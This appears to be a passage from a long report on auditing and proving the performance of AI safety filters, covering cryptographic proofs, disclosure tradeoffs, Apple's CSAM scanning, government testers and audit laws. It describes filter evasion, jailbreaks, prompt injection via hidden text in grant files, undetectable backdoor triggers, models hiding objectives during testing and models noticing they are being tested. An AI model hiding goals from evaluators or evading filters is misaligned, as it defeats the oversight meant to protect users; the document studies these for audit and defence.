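Another theorem concerns filters that read the main model's answers, including filters that use more computing than the model. According to the theorem, for any model there is another whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. That measure may be artificial. In the proof, an output is harmful because of a message locked inside it, which no efficient filter can read. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, output filters are easy to build.

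Both results show that bad cases exist, but they don't show that such cases are common. The main model in the first theorem has to decode hidden puzzles and act on them, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behavior may be "contrived". But they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason to distrust claims that a filter stops every attack, but it doesn't show how often filters in use fail.

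The theorems also don't cover filters with access to the main model's internals. Anthropic's probe has such access, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it. But access alone isn't enough, since the probes in Karne's study caught under a quarter of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make an AI system safe. Their theorems support this if "safe" means guaranteed against every possible attack on every possible model, but they do not show that filters are useless against the people who actually try to misuse a model.

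### The value of an incomplete filter

Even a perfect filter affects only the requests that reach it. Someone with a harmful aim can use an open model with no filter, a competitor's product, or a service the deployer has left unfiltered.

Suppose the deployer's filter checks 80% of the harmful requests people want to make, and half of those it blocks succeed by another route. With the earlier catch rate of 69.3% to 99.3%, the filter would prevent only about 28% to 40% of the harmful requests from succeeding. The 80% and the half are invented, and testing the classifier could not reveal the real figures.

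But a filter that people can get past can also prevent harm, by making misuse take longer. Suppose a harmful project would take someone 200 hours alone and 120 hours with an unfiltered assistant. If getting past the filter takes 100 hours, the assistant no longer saves any time.

Clymer and colleagues build their safety case on this idea. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get answers to them while the developer records how long each success takes. The developer adds time for the account bans an attacker would face, then combines the result with an estimate of how long people would be willing to keep trying. Finally, it compares the risk with the protected assistant to the risk if nobody had released the assistant, because people could cause some of the harm without it.

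On this view, the time an attack takes matters more than the miss rate. A classifier that misses 5% of an audit set but takes weeks to defeat may prevent more harm than one that misses 1% but has a weakness anyone can look up.

Proofs could support two premises of such a safety case. Proofs of identity would help establish that the safeguards in use are at least as strong as those the red team tested, and attestations on live traffic could help show that the safeguards stay switched on. Proofs cannot establish that the requests are representative or that the red team is more capable than real attackers. The safety case also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't show that the filter would slow down a well-funded group.

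### False alarms

Filters also take up harmless users' time and may deny them help altogether. A deployer can lower the classifier's miss rate by flagging more requests, including harmless ones, so it should also prove the false-alarm rate for the same classifier at the same threshold.

A false-alarm rate also covers only the kinds of prompt it was measured on. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard to catch indirect requests and tested it on several kinds of harmless prompt. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the original guardrail. Each threshold was again set to flag 1% of a separate pool of ordinary prompts.

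| Training | Caught, of indirect requests Gemma answered | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, same prompts worded indirectly | False alarms, prompts with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| The same, plus harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
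| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

A deployer using the guardrail in the second row could truthfully prove a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary prompts, even though the guardrail blocks about one in six harmless prompts with indirect wording and one in nine that contain an alarming word, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. The overall average would not show these higher rates to the people most affected by them, so the auditor should ask for separate false-alarm counts for different kinds of harmless prompt.

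Some false alarms can harm people. The fictional deployer blocks 4,995 harmless prompts each day. If one in a thousand of those came from someone who urgently needed medical information, the filter would turn away about five such people a day.

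## What must be made public for a proof to mean anything?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the deployer's weights but reveals the statement it proves, and the proof is useful to outsiders only to the extent that they can understand that statement. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes such proofs to resolve an "intractable conflict" between laws that require auditable AI systems and companies' need to protect their models. The proofs can resolve that conflict for the weights, but the deployer faces it again when deciding how much to publish about the test.

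Suppose the fictional deployer publishes only the claim that its classifier missed 1% of the harmful prompts in a secret test, along with a valid proof. An adversary would learn almost nothing from this, but neither would customers, who couldn't tell whether the test consisted of 3,000 requests by skilled attackers or 3,000 variations on "How do I build a bomb?"

The deployer could instead publish all 3,000 harmful prompts and mark the 30 that the classifier missed. Customers could then judge how hard the test was, whether the labels were right and how serious the misses were, but an adversary would also have 30 prompts that get past the classifier.

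Most of the danger in publishing the test prompts comes from marking which ones the classifier missed. Without the marks, an adversary could still find the misses by sending all 3,000 prompts. But if the deployer bans accounts after five blocked prompts, the 2,970 blocked prompts would use up 594 accounts, or about 20 per miss. The adversary would need as many accounts per miss with any other collection of harmful prompts that had a 1% miss rate. With the misses marked, one account would be enough. An unmarked set still carries some risk, because someone with an approximate copy of the classifier could pick out the most likely misses and send those first.

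### What each disclosure gives away

| Item | What the public learns | What an adversary learns | A coarser disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | What counts as a miss | Where the line between allowed and forbidden runs | Short definitions and a hash of the full text |
| List of harm categories | Which harms the test left out | Which harms the filter may ignore | None needed |
| Architecture | Whether the classifier reads prompts, replies or both | Which disguises to try | The classifier's position and inputs, without the layer sizes |
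| Threshold | Very little | Very little, unless the service returns scores | A commitment that covers the weights and the threshold |
| Audit set | How hard the test was | A collection of harmful prompts | The source, a hash and a random sample |
| Scores by category | Where the filter is weak | How hard their own goal is | A limit that every category meets |
| Individual misses | How serious the failures are | Prompts that work | Counts by severity, with the prompts released after repair |
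| Failed certificates | Which guarantees the deployer could not prove | Almost nothing | The number of attempts and failures |

The list of categories the classifier covers should be public. If it omits stalking, customers need to know, and a stalker could find out anyway by sending a prompt or two. The full policy is a harder case because it may specify, for example, how much detail about a pathogen is acceptable, and an adversary could use that to keep each request just within the limit. Short public definitions would be enough for most readers. A hash of the full text, published before the audit, would stop the deployer from changing what counts as a miss after seeing the results.

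The deployer has to hash the text together with a long random string, as it does when it commits to its weights. Without the string, others could find a short text by guessing. For example, a selection from 20 standard categories has only about a million possibilities, and a laptop could hash them all.

The threshold alone gives customers limited information because it depends on the classifier's scoring scale. If the deployer squared every score and changed the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, every verdict would stay the same. Customers mainly need to know that the deployer used the same threshold to measure both error rates and to classify live traffic, which a commitment can show without revealing the number.

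The auditor can publish a sample of the audit set and let readers check that the sampled prompts belong to the full set. The auditor first hashes each prompt with its own random string, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. These hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one is its root. Once the root is public, the auditor can prove that a given prompt was one of the 3,000 by revealing 12 other hashes from the tree, without revealing any other prompt.

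After the audit, a random draw that neither side controls could select 100 of the harmful prompts for publication. If readers found all 100 realistic and correctly labelled, they could be 95% confident that at least 97% of the full set was too. On average, the classifier would have missed one of the 100, but the auditor wouldn't say which.

The auditor could publish the remaining prompts later. Doing so after a zero-knowledge audit uses up no future tests, because the prompts can't be reused, but after an enclave audit, each published prompt leaves one fewer for the next audit. In both cases, the auditor should hold back prompts that themselves contain dangerous information.

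Publishing miss rates by category reveals weak spots to adversaries as well as customers. Suppose the audit set has ten categories of 300 prompts, with one miss in each of nine categories and 21 in the tenth. The overall miss rate is 1%, but the tenth category's is 7%. Naming that category would encourage people who want that kind of help but would be no use to anyone with a different aim. The deployer could instead prove that no category has a miss rate above 7%. This would warn customers about a weak spot without identifying the category, but a customer who cares mainly about one category would still need that category's miss rate.

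The severity of the misses matters as much as their number, since 30 misses could be rude jokes or dangerous recipes that work. If the auditor grades each prompt for severity before the audit, the deployer can prove that none of the misses are in the highest grade. The misses should be published only after the classifier is fixed, rather than on a set date. A retrained classifier may still miss the same kinds of prompts, so the auditor should first check that it blocks the missed prompts and reworded versions of them. Even then, other companies' filters may let them through, because Karne found that different monitors often miss the same requests.

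Region certificates need a public definition of the region. Kezins and colleagues define harmful behavior by their sample of toxic records, so nobody can interpret the result without knowing which records they used. Failures need to be public too, because a deployer could otherwise try 50 ways of grouping the records into boxes and publish only the one that passed. Publishing failures poses little security risk, since nobody can readily turn a failed box into a working prompt.

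### Secret lists of abuse images

Online services that look for child sexual abuse material have long faced the same conflict. They compare a fingerprint of each uploaded photo with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, which in the United States comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple hosts on its website, Bellare argues that users should not learn what is in the database. But then users also can't tell whether it contains anything other than abuse images. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) criticises the usual practice for lacking transparency and for requiring providers to have access to all of their users' photos.

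Even the fingerprints are sensitive, because they are perceptual hashes, which are designed to survive changes such as cropping and compression and so preserve some information about the picture. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) found all the commonly used kinds vulnerable to an attack that recovers information about the image from its hash, and concludes that services should protect the hashes almost as carefully as the images. An ordinary cryptographic hash doesn't have this weakness, because changing one letter of a text changes the whole hash. But the vectors inside a guardrail resemble perceptual hashes, since similar texts have nearby vectors, so a deployer that publishes the vectors of its audit prompts may reveal the prompts.

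In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to do part of the matching on users' own devices. The threat model that Apple (2021) published describes these steps:

1. Child-safety organisations send Apple their lists of hashes. Apple keeps only hashes submitted by organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions.
2. Apple encrypts the combined list, includes it in an operating system that is the same worldwide, and publishes a root hash. Users can compare this with the root hash on their own device.
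3. The device compares each photo on its way to iCloud with the list, without learning the result, and attaches an encrypted voucher.
4. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only if the account exceeds a threshold, initially 30 matches.
5. A second perceptual hash and then a human reviewer check low-resolution copies before Apple reports anyone.

Publishing the threshold lets offenders know that a small number of listed images would go unnoticed, but it also lets outsiders check Apple's claim that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account is below one in a trillion. Apple found 3 false matches among 100 million photos and cautiously assumed a rate of one per million. At that rate, if false matches are independent, an account would need about six million photos to have a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the threshold of 30 matches.

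Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* calls this procedure fairly reasonable for accidental matches, but says it fails if someone deliberately creates harmless images that match. This became a practical concern that same month, when people recovered a pre-release version of Apple's hash function and published tools for making images with identical hashes, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique by security researchers including Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest.

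The dispute over the list itself is more relevant to guardrails. A matching root hash shows that a user has the same list as everyone else, but not what is on it. Educated Guesswork notes that the worldwide list could include entries meant for one country, and Apple's servers would separate those from the rest. The device also reports its own root hash, so a compromised device could display the correct hash while using a different list.

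Apple offered to prove to auditors, on its own premises, that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly. Educated Guesswork expressed surprise that Apple hadn't provided a zero-knowledge proof that anyone could check. Such a proof would have removed the need to trust the auditors on this point, but it would have shown only that organisations in two jurisdictions had submitted each hash.

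*Bugs in our Pockets* gives two reasons why requiring two organisations to approve each hash may not be enough. Two governments could collude, and the paper asks what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. An attacker could also alter a real abuse image so that its hash matched a political photograph. Both organisations would approve the hash in good faith, and the list would still target the photograph. The paper concludes that even a meaningful audit depends on trusting that the targeted content "is what it purports to be".

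Apple's best answer was human review. A lawful photograph on the list would not lead to a report unless someone also coerced the reviewers. Review is a good safeguard against mistakes, but it depends on Apple's staff and its promise to refuse governments' requests. Apple said it couldn't check the source images because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess them. Apple delayed the launch and, according to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*, later scrapped the plan.

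### Proofs the public can check

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) responded to this criticism with three kinds of proof for such systems. The last column of the table adapts each one to a guardrail.

| Proof | What it shows | What users still have to trust | Guardrail equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside groups approve the list | Particular groups endorse this exact list | The groups' judgment and independence | Named bodies sign the hashes of the policy and audit set |
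| A particular lawful image is not on the list | The list leaves that image alone | The list's treatment of every other image | A proof that the classifier passes a particular harmless prompt |
| Users eventually learn of false matches | The system cannot hide these errors forever | The handling of their photos before the notice | A notice to users whose harmless prompts the classifier blocked |

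The second proof lets critics choose what to check. Someone worried about censorship could ask for proof that a well-known photograph of the Tiananmen protests is not on the list. But if anyone could ask about any image, a refusal would suggest that the image was on the list, and offenders could use this to test their collections. So someone has to decide which images qualify as lawful. A guardrail deployer would face the same problem with harmful prompts. If it proved that the classifier blocks 99 named prompts but declined to do so for the hundredth, the refusal would reveal a prompt that the classifier misses.

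Users can already see a guardrail's verdict on a harmless prompt by sending the prompt. A proof adds evidence that the verdict came from the same committed classifier that serves everyone else.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and efficient, but acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) also does not rely on technology alone. It suggests that child-protection charities agree on one list, publish its Merkle root, and make every query fail if the list no longer matches the root. These measures fix which list is in use, but the paper relies on a third party to inspect the list and show that it contains only abuse images. The law currently obstructs such inspections, though the paper expects this to be relatively easy to change.

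Users can also help check a secret list, one entry at a time. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) propose that whoever supplies an entry should sign it. A user whose file matches an entry would receive a proof of the entry's origin, which they could show to a judge, a journalist or the public. This reveals little to the user, who already has the file. A guardrail deployer could similarly give each blocked user a signed record of the prompt, the verdict and the category of harm. Such records would help expose false alarms, but not harmful prompts that the classifier failed to block.

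Thomas and colleagues restrict their proposal to known harmful content. They note that finding new harmful content often takes machine-learning classifiers or human review, which need direct access to the content or extra safeguards against false alarms. A list of known content is also easier to audit than a guardrail, because it is finite and someone with legal permission could inspect every source image. Since a guardrail has no such list, even full disclosure of its policy and audit set would leave its behavior on other prompts uncertain.

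### A hidden model that scores grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), a more recent proposal, considers public agencies that use a hidden language model to help score grant applications. Like a guardrail, the model judges new material. If applicants knew the model and its scoring rubric, they could tailor their applications to it instead of improving their research. But they need some assurance that the agency judged everyone by the same rubric.

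When the agency adopts the policy, it would publish a signed manifest in a public log so that it can't quietly change the rules later. The manifest would contain hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. The model would score each proposal in an enclave, which would sign a record containing the scores, along with hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the model's full input. An auditor could confirm that the enclave ran the approved configuration, that the scored file was the one submitted, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

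Applicants may hide instructions to the model in white text or in a file's metadata, so the software strips out hidden content and lists anything suspicious in a report attached to the record. This cleaning happens outside the enclave, so the hardware attestation doesn't cover it. To check it, an auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare the hashes. Any guardrail that alters text before classifying it needs a similar check.

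Publishing only hashes keeps the rubric secret, but it also prevents applicants from judging it. Bicakci cites research that found that a proposal's length, its framing and signs of the applicant's institution bias language models' scores. A rubric that gave extra points to famous universities would pass every check in the design. Bicakci states that attestation doesn't prove that the rubric is valid or that the model is unbiased. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the manifest itself, and Bicakci would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to hold it. The paper presents a design and reports no tests of a working system.

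The secrecy may also be weaker than the paper suggests. The paper argues that applicants can't systematically exploit a model whose behavior they can't observe. But they receive score reports, and the model's output includes written reasons and a score for each part of the rubric. Applicants who compared their reports could reconstruct much of the rubric. An applicant may get only a few reports a year, but someone attacking a guardrail can collect thousands of verdicts in a day, so a deployer that copied this design should return much less than the grant agency does, such as the verdict, a broad category of harm and the hash of the classifier.

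## Could an auditor with confidential access do the job instead?

A deployer could avoid much of the difficulty of deciding what to publish by letting a trusted auditor examine the classifier in confidence. The auditor could read all 30 missed prompts, judge how dangerous they are, and publish only a conclusion, much as financial auditors do with a company's accounts. This requires no cryptography, but the public has to trust that the auditor is skilled and honest, and that the deployer showed the auditor the real system.

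### What government testers received

The best-documented cases involve the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Both are government bodies that test AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe the access each company gave the people testing its safeguards.

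| | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI | OpenAI, to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Several versions of its classifiers, some before launch | Prototypes of its safeguards |
| Main model | Versions from unprotected to fully protected | Versions without some guardrails |
| View inside the filter | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of its monitor models |
| Documents | System design, known weaknesses, detailed content rules | Internal policy on biological misuse |
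| Special conditions | Daily contact at critical times | Account bans and some protections switched off |

Neither company listed its filters' weights among these items, but the scores let Anthropic's testers see when a rewording had nearly worked, which is one of the advantages that having the weights would have given them.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers, changed how it enforced its policies, and corrected product settings that had let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. A proved miss rate would not have revealed those faulty settings, because it covers only texts that reach the classifier. Anthropic patched several weaknesses, and one attack led it to restructure its safeguards. CAISI also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and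 OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

The public learned much less than the testers. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. Most of the public detail therefore comes from the companies whose systems were tested, and neither company's account includes a miss rate.

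OpenAI did report AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account. This finding is arguably more useful than a miss rate because it describes how much effort an attack takes. But outsiders cannot check it or use it to compare OpenAI's filter with Anthropic's.

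### Is it enough to query the system?

Auditors often get far less access than this. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds:

- **Black-box access** lets auditors choose inputs and see the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as scores.
- **White-box access** includes the weights and the ability to retrain the model.
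- **Outside-the-box access** covers documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

AISI and CAISI had a combination of grey-box and outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because an auditor who can only query the whole system cannot study its filters separately. In Karne's experiment, Gemma without any filter declined about 91% of the harmful requests in their original wording. An auditor sending those requests to Gemma with a filter that did nothing would still have seen the system stop about 91% of them.

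Black-box access also makes it harder to search for weaknesses. If a prompt has 200 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000, there are about 10 million ways to change a single token. An auditor without the weights would have to choose among these changes largely by guesswork. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how strongly the score responds to each part of the prompt and try the most promising changes first. Information from outside the model also helps. For example, an auditor who knows which topics the training data left out can write test prompts about them.

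*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This goes too far, since a deployer could recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. But anonymous queries do at least test the system that customers use, which inspecting weights in a secure room does not.

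Unlike ordinary queries, a zero-knowledge proof of a test score isolates the classifier, so the main model's refusals cannot hide a weak filter. But it otherwise gives the auditor less information than queries would, because the auditor cannot use each verdict to choose the next prompt and may learn only the totals. The criticism of black-box audits therefore also applies to these proofs. They can confirm the result of a fixed test, but somebody still has to look for weaknesses the test does not cover.

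Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, gives a further reason for deeper access. Several recent models have written in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test, and evaluators who can't see that reasoning could easily miss this. A plain classifier doesn't write out any reasoning, but guardrails built from larger language models might raise the same problem.

An auditor can have deep access without receiving a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own programs on the deployer's servers through a remote interface, or work on site in a secure room. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. The remote interface would need careful design, because some outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. For example, if it returned an internal value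 of 1.5 and also returned 3, the product of that value and a weight, the auditor could divide 3 by 1.5 to find that the weight is 2.

### Auditors and proofs compared

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave attestation | Confidential auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the public must trust | Whoever wrote and labelled the test | The same people, and the hardware's makers and operators | The auditor, and the deployer's honesty towards the auditor |
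| Depth of inspection | A fixed calculation | A fixed calculation, which can use secret prompts | Open-ended, within the access allowed |
| Main cost | Days of computing | Minutes or hours of computing | Weeks or months of expert work |
| Link to the classifier in service | The same commitment in later proofs | The same hash in live attestations | The deployer's word, unless the auditor adds a technical check |

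The zero-knowledge proofs for the example audit would cost far less than OpenAI's testing of its biological safeguards, because the proofs only confirm a count, while the testers were looking for unknown weaknesses. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, which would cost more than $750,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. For a classifier with just over a billion weights, the proofs would take 6 to 9 days on one graphics processor, or about $290 to $430 at an assumed $2 an hour. A deployer that bought only the proofs would still have to pay people to write and label the prompts.

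Expert audits also need time, which launch schedules often don't allow. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. But AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards ran from May to August 2025.

Lycklama and colleagues point out that even a trusted auditor is not enough for a reliable audit, because participants can submit something different from what they used, whether by mistake or on purpose. AISI and CAISI tested some released systems as well as prototypes, which reduces this problem until the next update. An auditor with the weights could solve it by checking that they match the deployer's published commitment. Later proofs or attestations could then show that live verdicts came from the classifier the auditor inspected.

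Lycklama and colleagues also require their system to identify anyone who breaks off an audit, since otherwise a dishonest participant could stop it without consequences. A contract with a human auditor should likewise let the auditor report a deployer who ends the audit early.

**Independence.** Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to invite the auditor back, so an auditor that wants future access has a reason to be lenient. Working closely with the developer can create another conflict of interest. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear misuse in partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and now uses it on Claude traffic. The agency knows the subject far better than most auditors would, but it would not be an independent judge of a filter it had helped to create. A cryptographic proof stops a friendly auditor from misreporting the score,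 but the auditor could still write an easy test.

**Security.** Human auditors can leak what they see, and testing unprotected models is also risky. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing arrangements, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

### The proposed 72-hour audit

The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that even good tests of a model's behavior cannot support some of the claims that laws now rely on. It gives the example of a model that hides an objective during testing. Such a model produces the same results as one that never had the objective, so the results cannot show that the objective is absent.

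For each law or guideline, they compare the level of access that its required evidence assumes with the level that independent auditors can normally get. If the auditors' level is lower, there is an "audit gap". They judge that known methods of controlled access could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but that tools now in wide use could not close the gap for California's SB 53.

These ratings are open to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu checked the original legal text for only 4 of their 21 instruments, and they acknowledge that the ratings partly reflect their own view of what access auditors should have. They also say California dropped civil penalties when SB 53 replaced an earlier bill, but SB 53 provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

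Their argument doesn't undermine a proved miss rate. They accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrow, measurable claims, and "this classifier misses about 1% of new prompts from this source" is such a claim. Behavioral tests are not adequate for showing that the classifier contains no hidden trigger, because a trigger can be too rare for any test to find.

To support harder claims, they propose a pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the developer supplies three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

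- a probe that predicts from the model's internal values whether the claim applies to a prompt
- an experiment that identifies components without which the model refuses much less often
- a comparison showing that the relevant internal pattern emerged during safety training

An independent verifier repeats the work inside an enclave, with a fixed computing budget and minimum standards set in advance, and publishes the outcome even if the evidence fails to meet those standards. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that by 2028 a company's submission under the EU AI Act could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit of this kind.

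The minimum standard for the probe, an AUROC of at least 0.95, is too weak for a filter. It means that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.95, their centres are 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is also 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless centre, so it falls at the centre of the harmful scores, and the probe would miss half of the harmful prompts. Seth and Sankarapu cite much better probes for deception, which caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at the same false-alarm rate. An auditor should instead set a maximum miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

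Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections. Some say that careful testing is enough in aviation and medicine, so it should be enough for AI. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail better than how AI fails, and that physics and chemistry limit how those devices can fail. Another objection is that methods for studying a model's internals are too immature. They reply that the pilot is voluntary and that, if it fails, laws should require less ambitious claims. Others say that the real problem is access. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the voluntary access auditors get today yields mostly behavioral evidence, which is enough for narrow claims but not for hidden properties, so auditors need new kinds of evidence as well as access.

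The worry they find hardest to answer is that internal evidence could be as misleading as behavioral tests. A verifier might reproduce a probe's results perfectly even though the pattern the probe detects has little to do with why the model refuses. They argue that agreement among three kinds of evidence is more convincing than any one of them. Agreement helps only if the three kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons, and they acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce the expected evidence.

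Research on AI control, which designs safeguards to work even if a model has harmful aims, raises a further objection. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control and internal evidence are used to answer different questions, and that laws often require evidence about the model itself. The objection still seems persuasive for a guardrail, because a separate filter should work whatever the main model's aims are. Its deployer therefore mainly needs to show that the filter works and stays switched on.

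The 72-hour audit may also be more practical for a classifier than for the largest main models. Seth and Sankarapu consider parts of the method feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not for those with 405 billion or more. At 16 bits each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100 processors. Most guardrail classifiers would fit on one H100. But a verifier with an enclave or access to the weights could still miss a planted trigger, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some are undetectable even with the weights.

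### What laws and pledges require

By late November 2026, several laws required large AI developers to describe or test their safeguards. The EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and SB 53 do not mention cryptographic proofs, so a deployer could offer one only as supporting evidence.

| Instrument | Does it cover filters? | What can stay confidential? | Would a proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, if they reduce a systemic risk | Trade secrets, but not from regulators | As supporting evidence |
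| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, it lists input and output filtering among possible safeguards | Commercial secrets, and details that would weaken the safeguards | As supporting evidence, but not in place of a required outside evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if they reduce a catastrophic risk | Trade secrets and security details, with a reason for each redaction | As supporting evidence for a published claim |
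| White House accord (voluntary) | Probably, as "controls, monitoring, and detection" | No stated rule, and reports go to a board committee | If the outside auditor accepts it |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors (voluntary) | In part | Whatever OpenAI redacts as confidential before publication | It could add evidence, but would not provide the promised access |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, so a company cannot use secrecy to keep regulators out. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which generally requires independent outside evaluations, with exceptions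 such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies that don't follow the Code can show compliance by other adequate means. These could include proofs, but a proved miss rate would cover only a small part of what Article 55 requires.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so a company accused of exaggerating its filter's catch rate could use a proof in its defence. Companies must keep the information they redact for five years. If they also published a hash of the full document, a regulator could later confirm that nobody had altered it.

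Two other California bills deal with auditors, described here in their 2025 forms. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Those bodies would have set their own standards, so they could have required tests of filters, decided what stayed confidential, and accepted proofs. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. It dealt with who may audit, not which safeguards they examine or whether a proof is good evidence. Later amendments may have changed both bills.

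Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, checking safety protocols and legal compliance. Such an audit would cover a classifier if the company's safety protocol relied on one, but a company can follow its protocol and still have a poor classifier. A proof could show the auditor that the approved classifier is the one in use, though it could not replace the independent audit. How much the public learns will depend on what companies are allowed to remove from the auditors' reports.

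Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. It names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could commission a different test. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* do not require companies to publish the auditor's findings.

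**Embedded evaluators.** Also in September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced its first four assessors, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. This is deeper access than AISI described in 2025, but most of the work concerns whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would detect it if they did not. None of the assignments that ITPro describes specifically tests the filters that screen users' prompts.

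Critics say that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

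The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require leading AI companies to host outside evaluators. OpenAI supports it, but neither it nor any other federal proposal Tam discusses has become law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Congress would still have to decide who licenses and pays the auditors, and whether companies must fix the problems they find.
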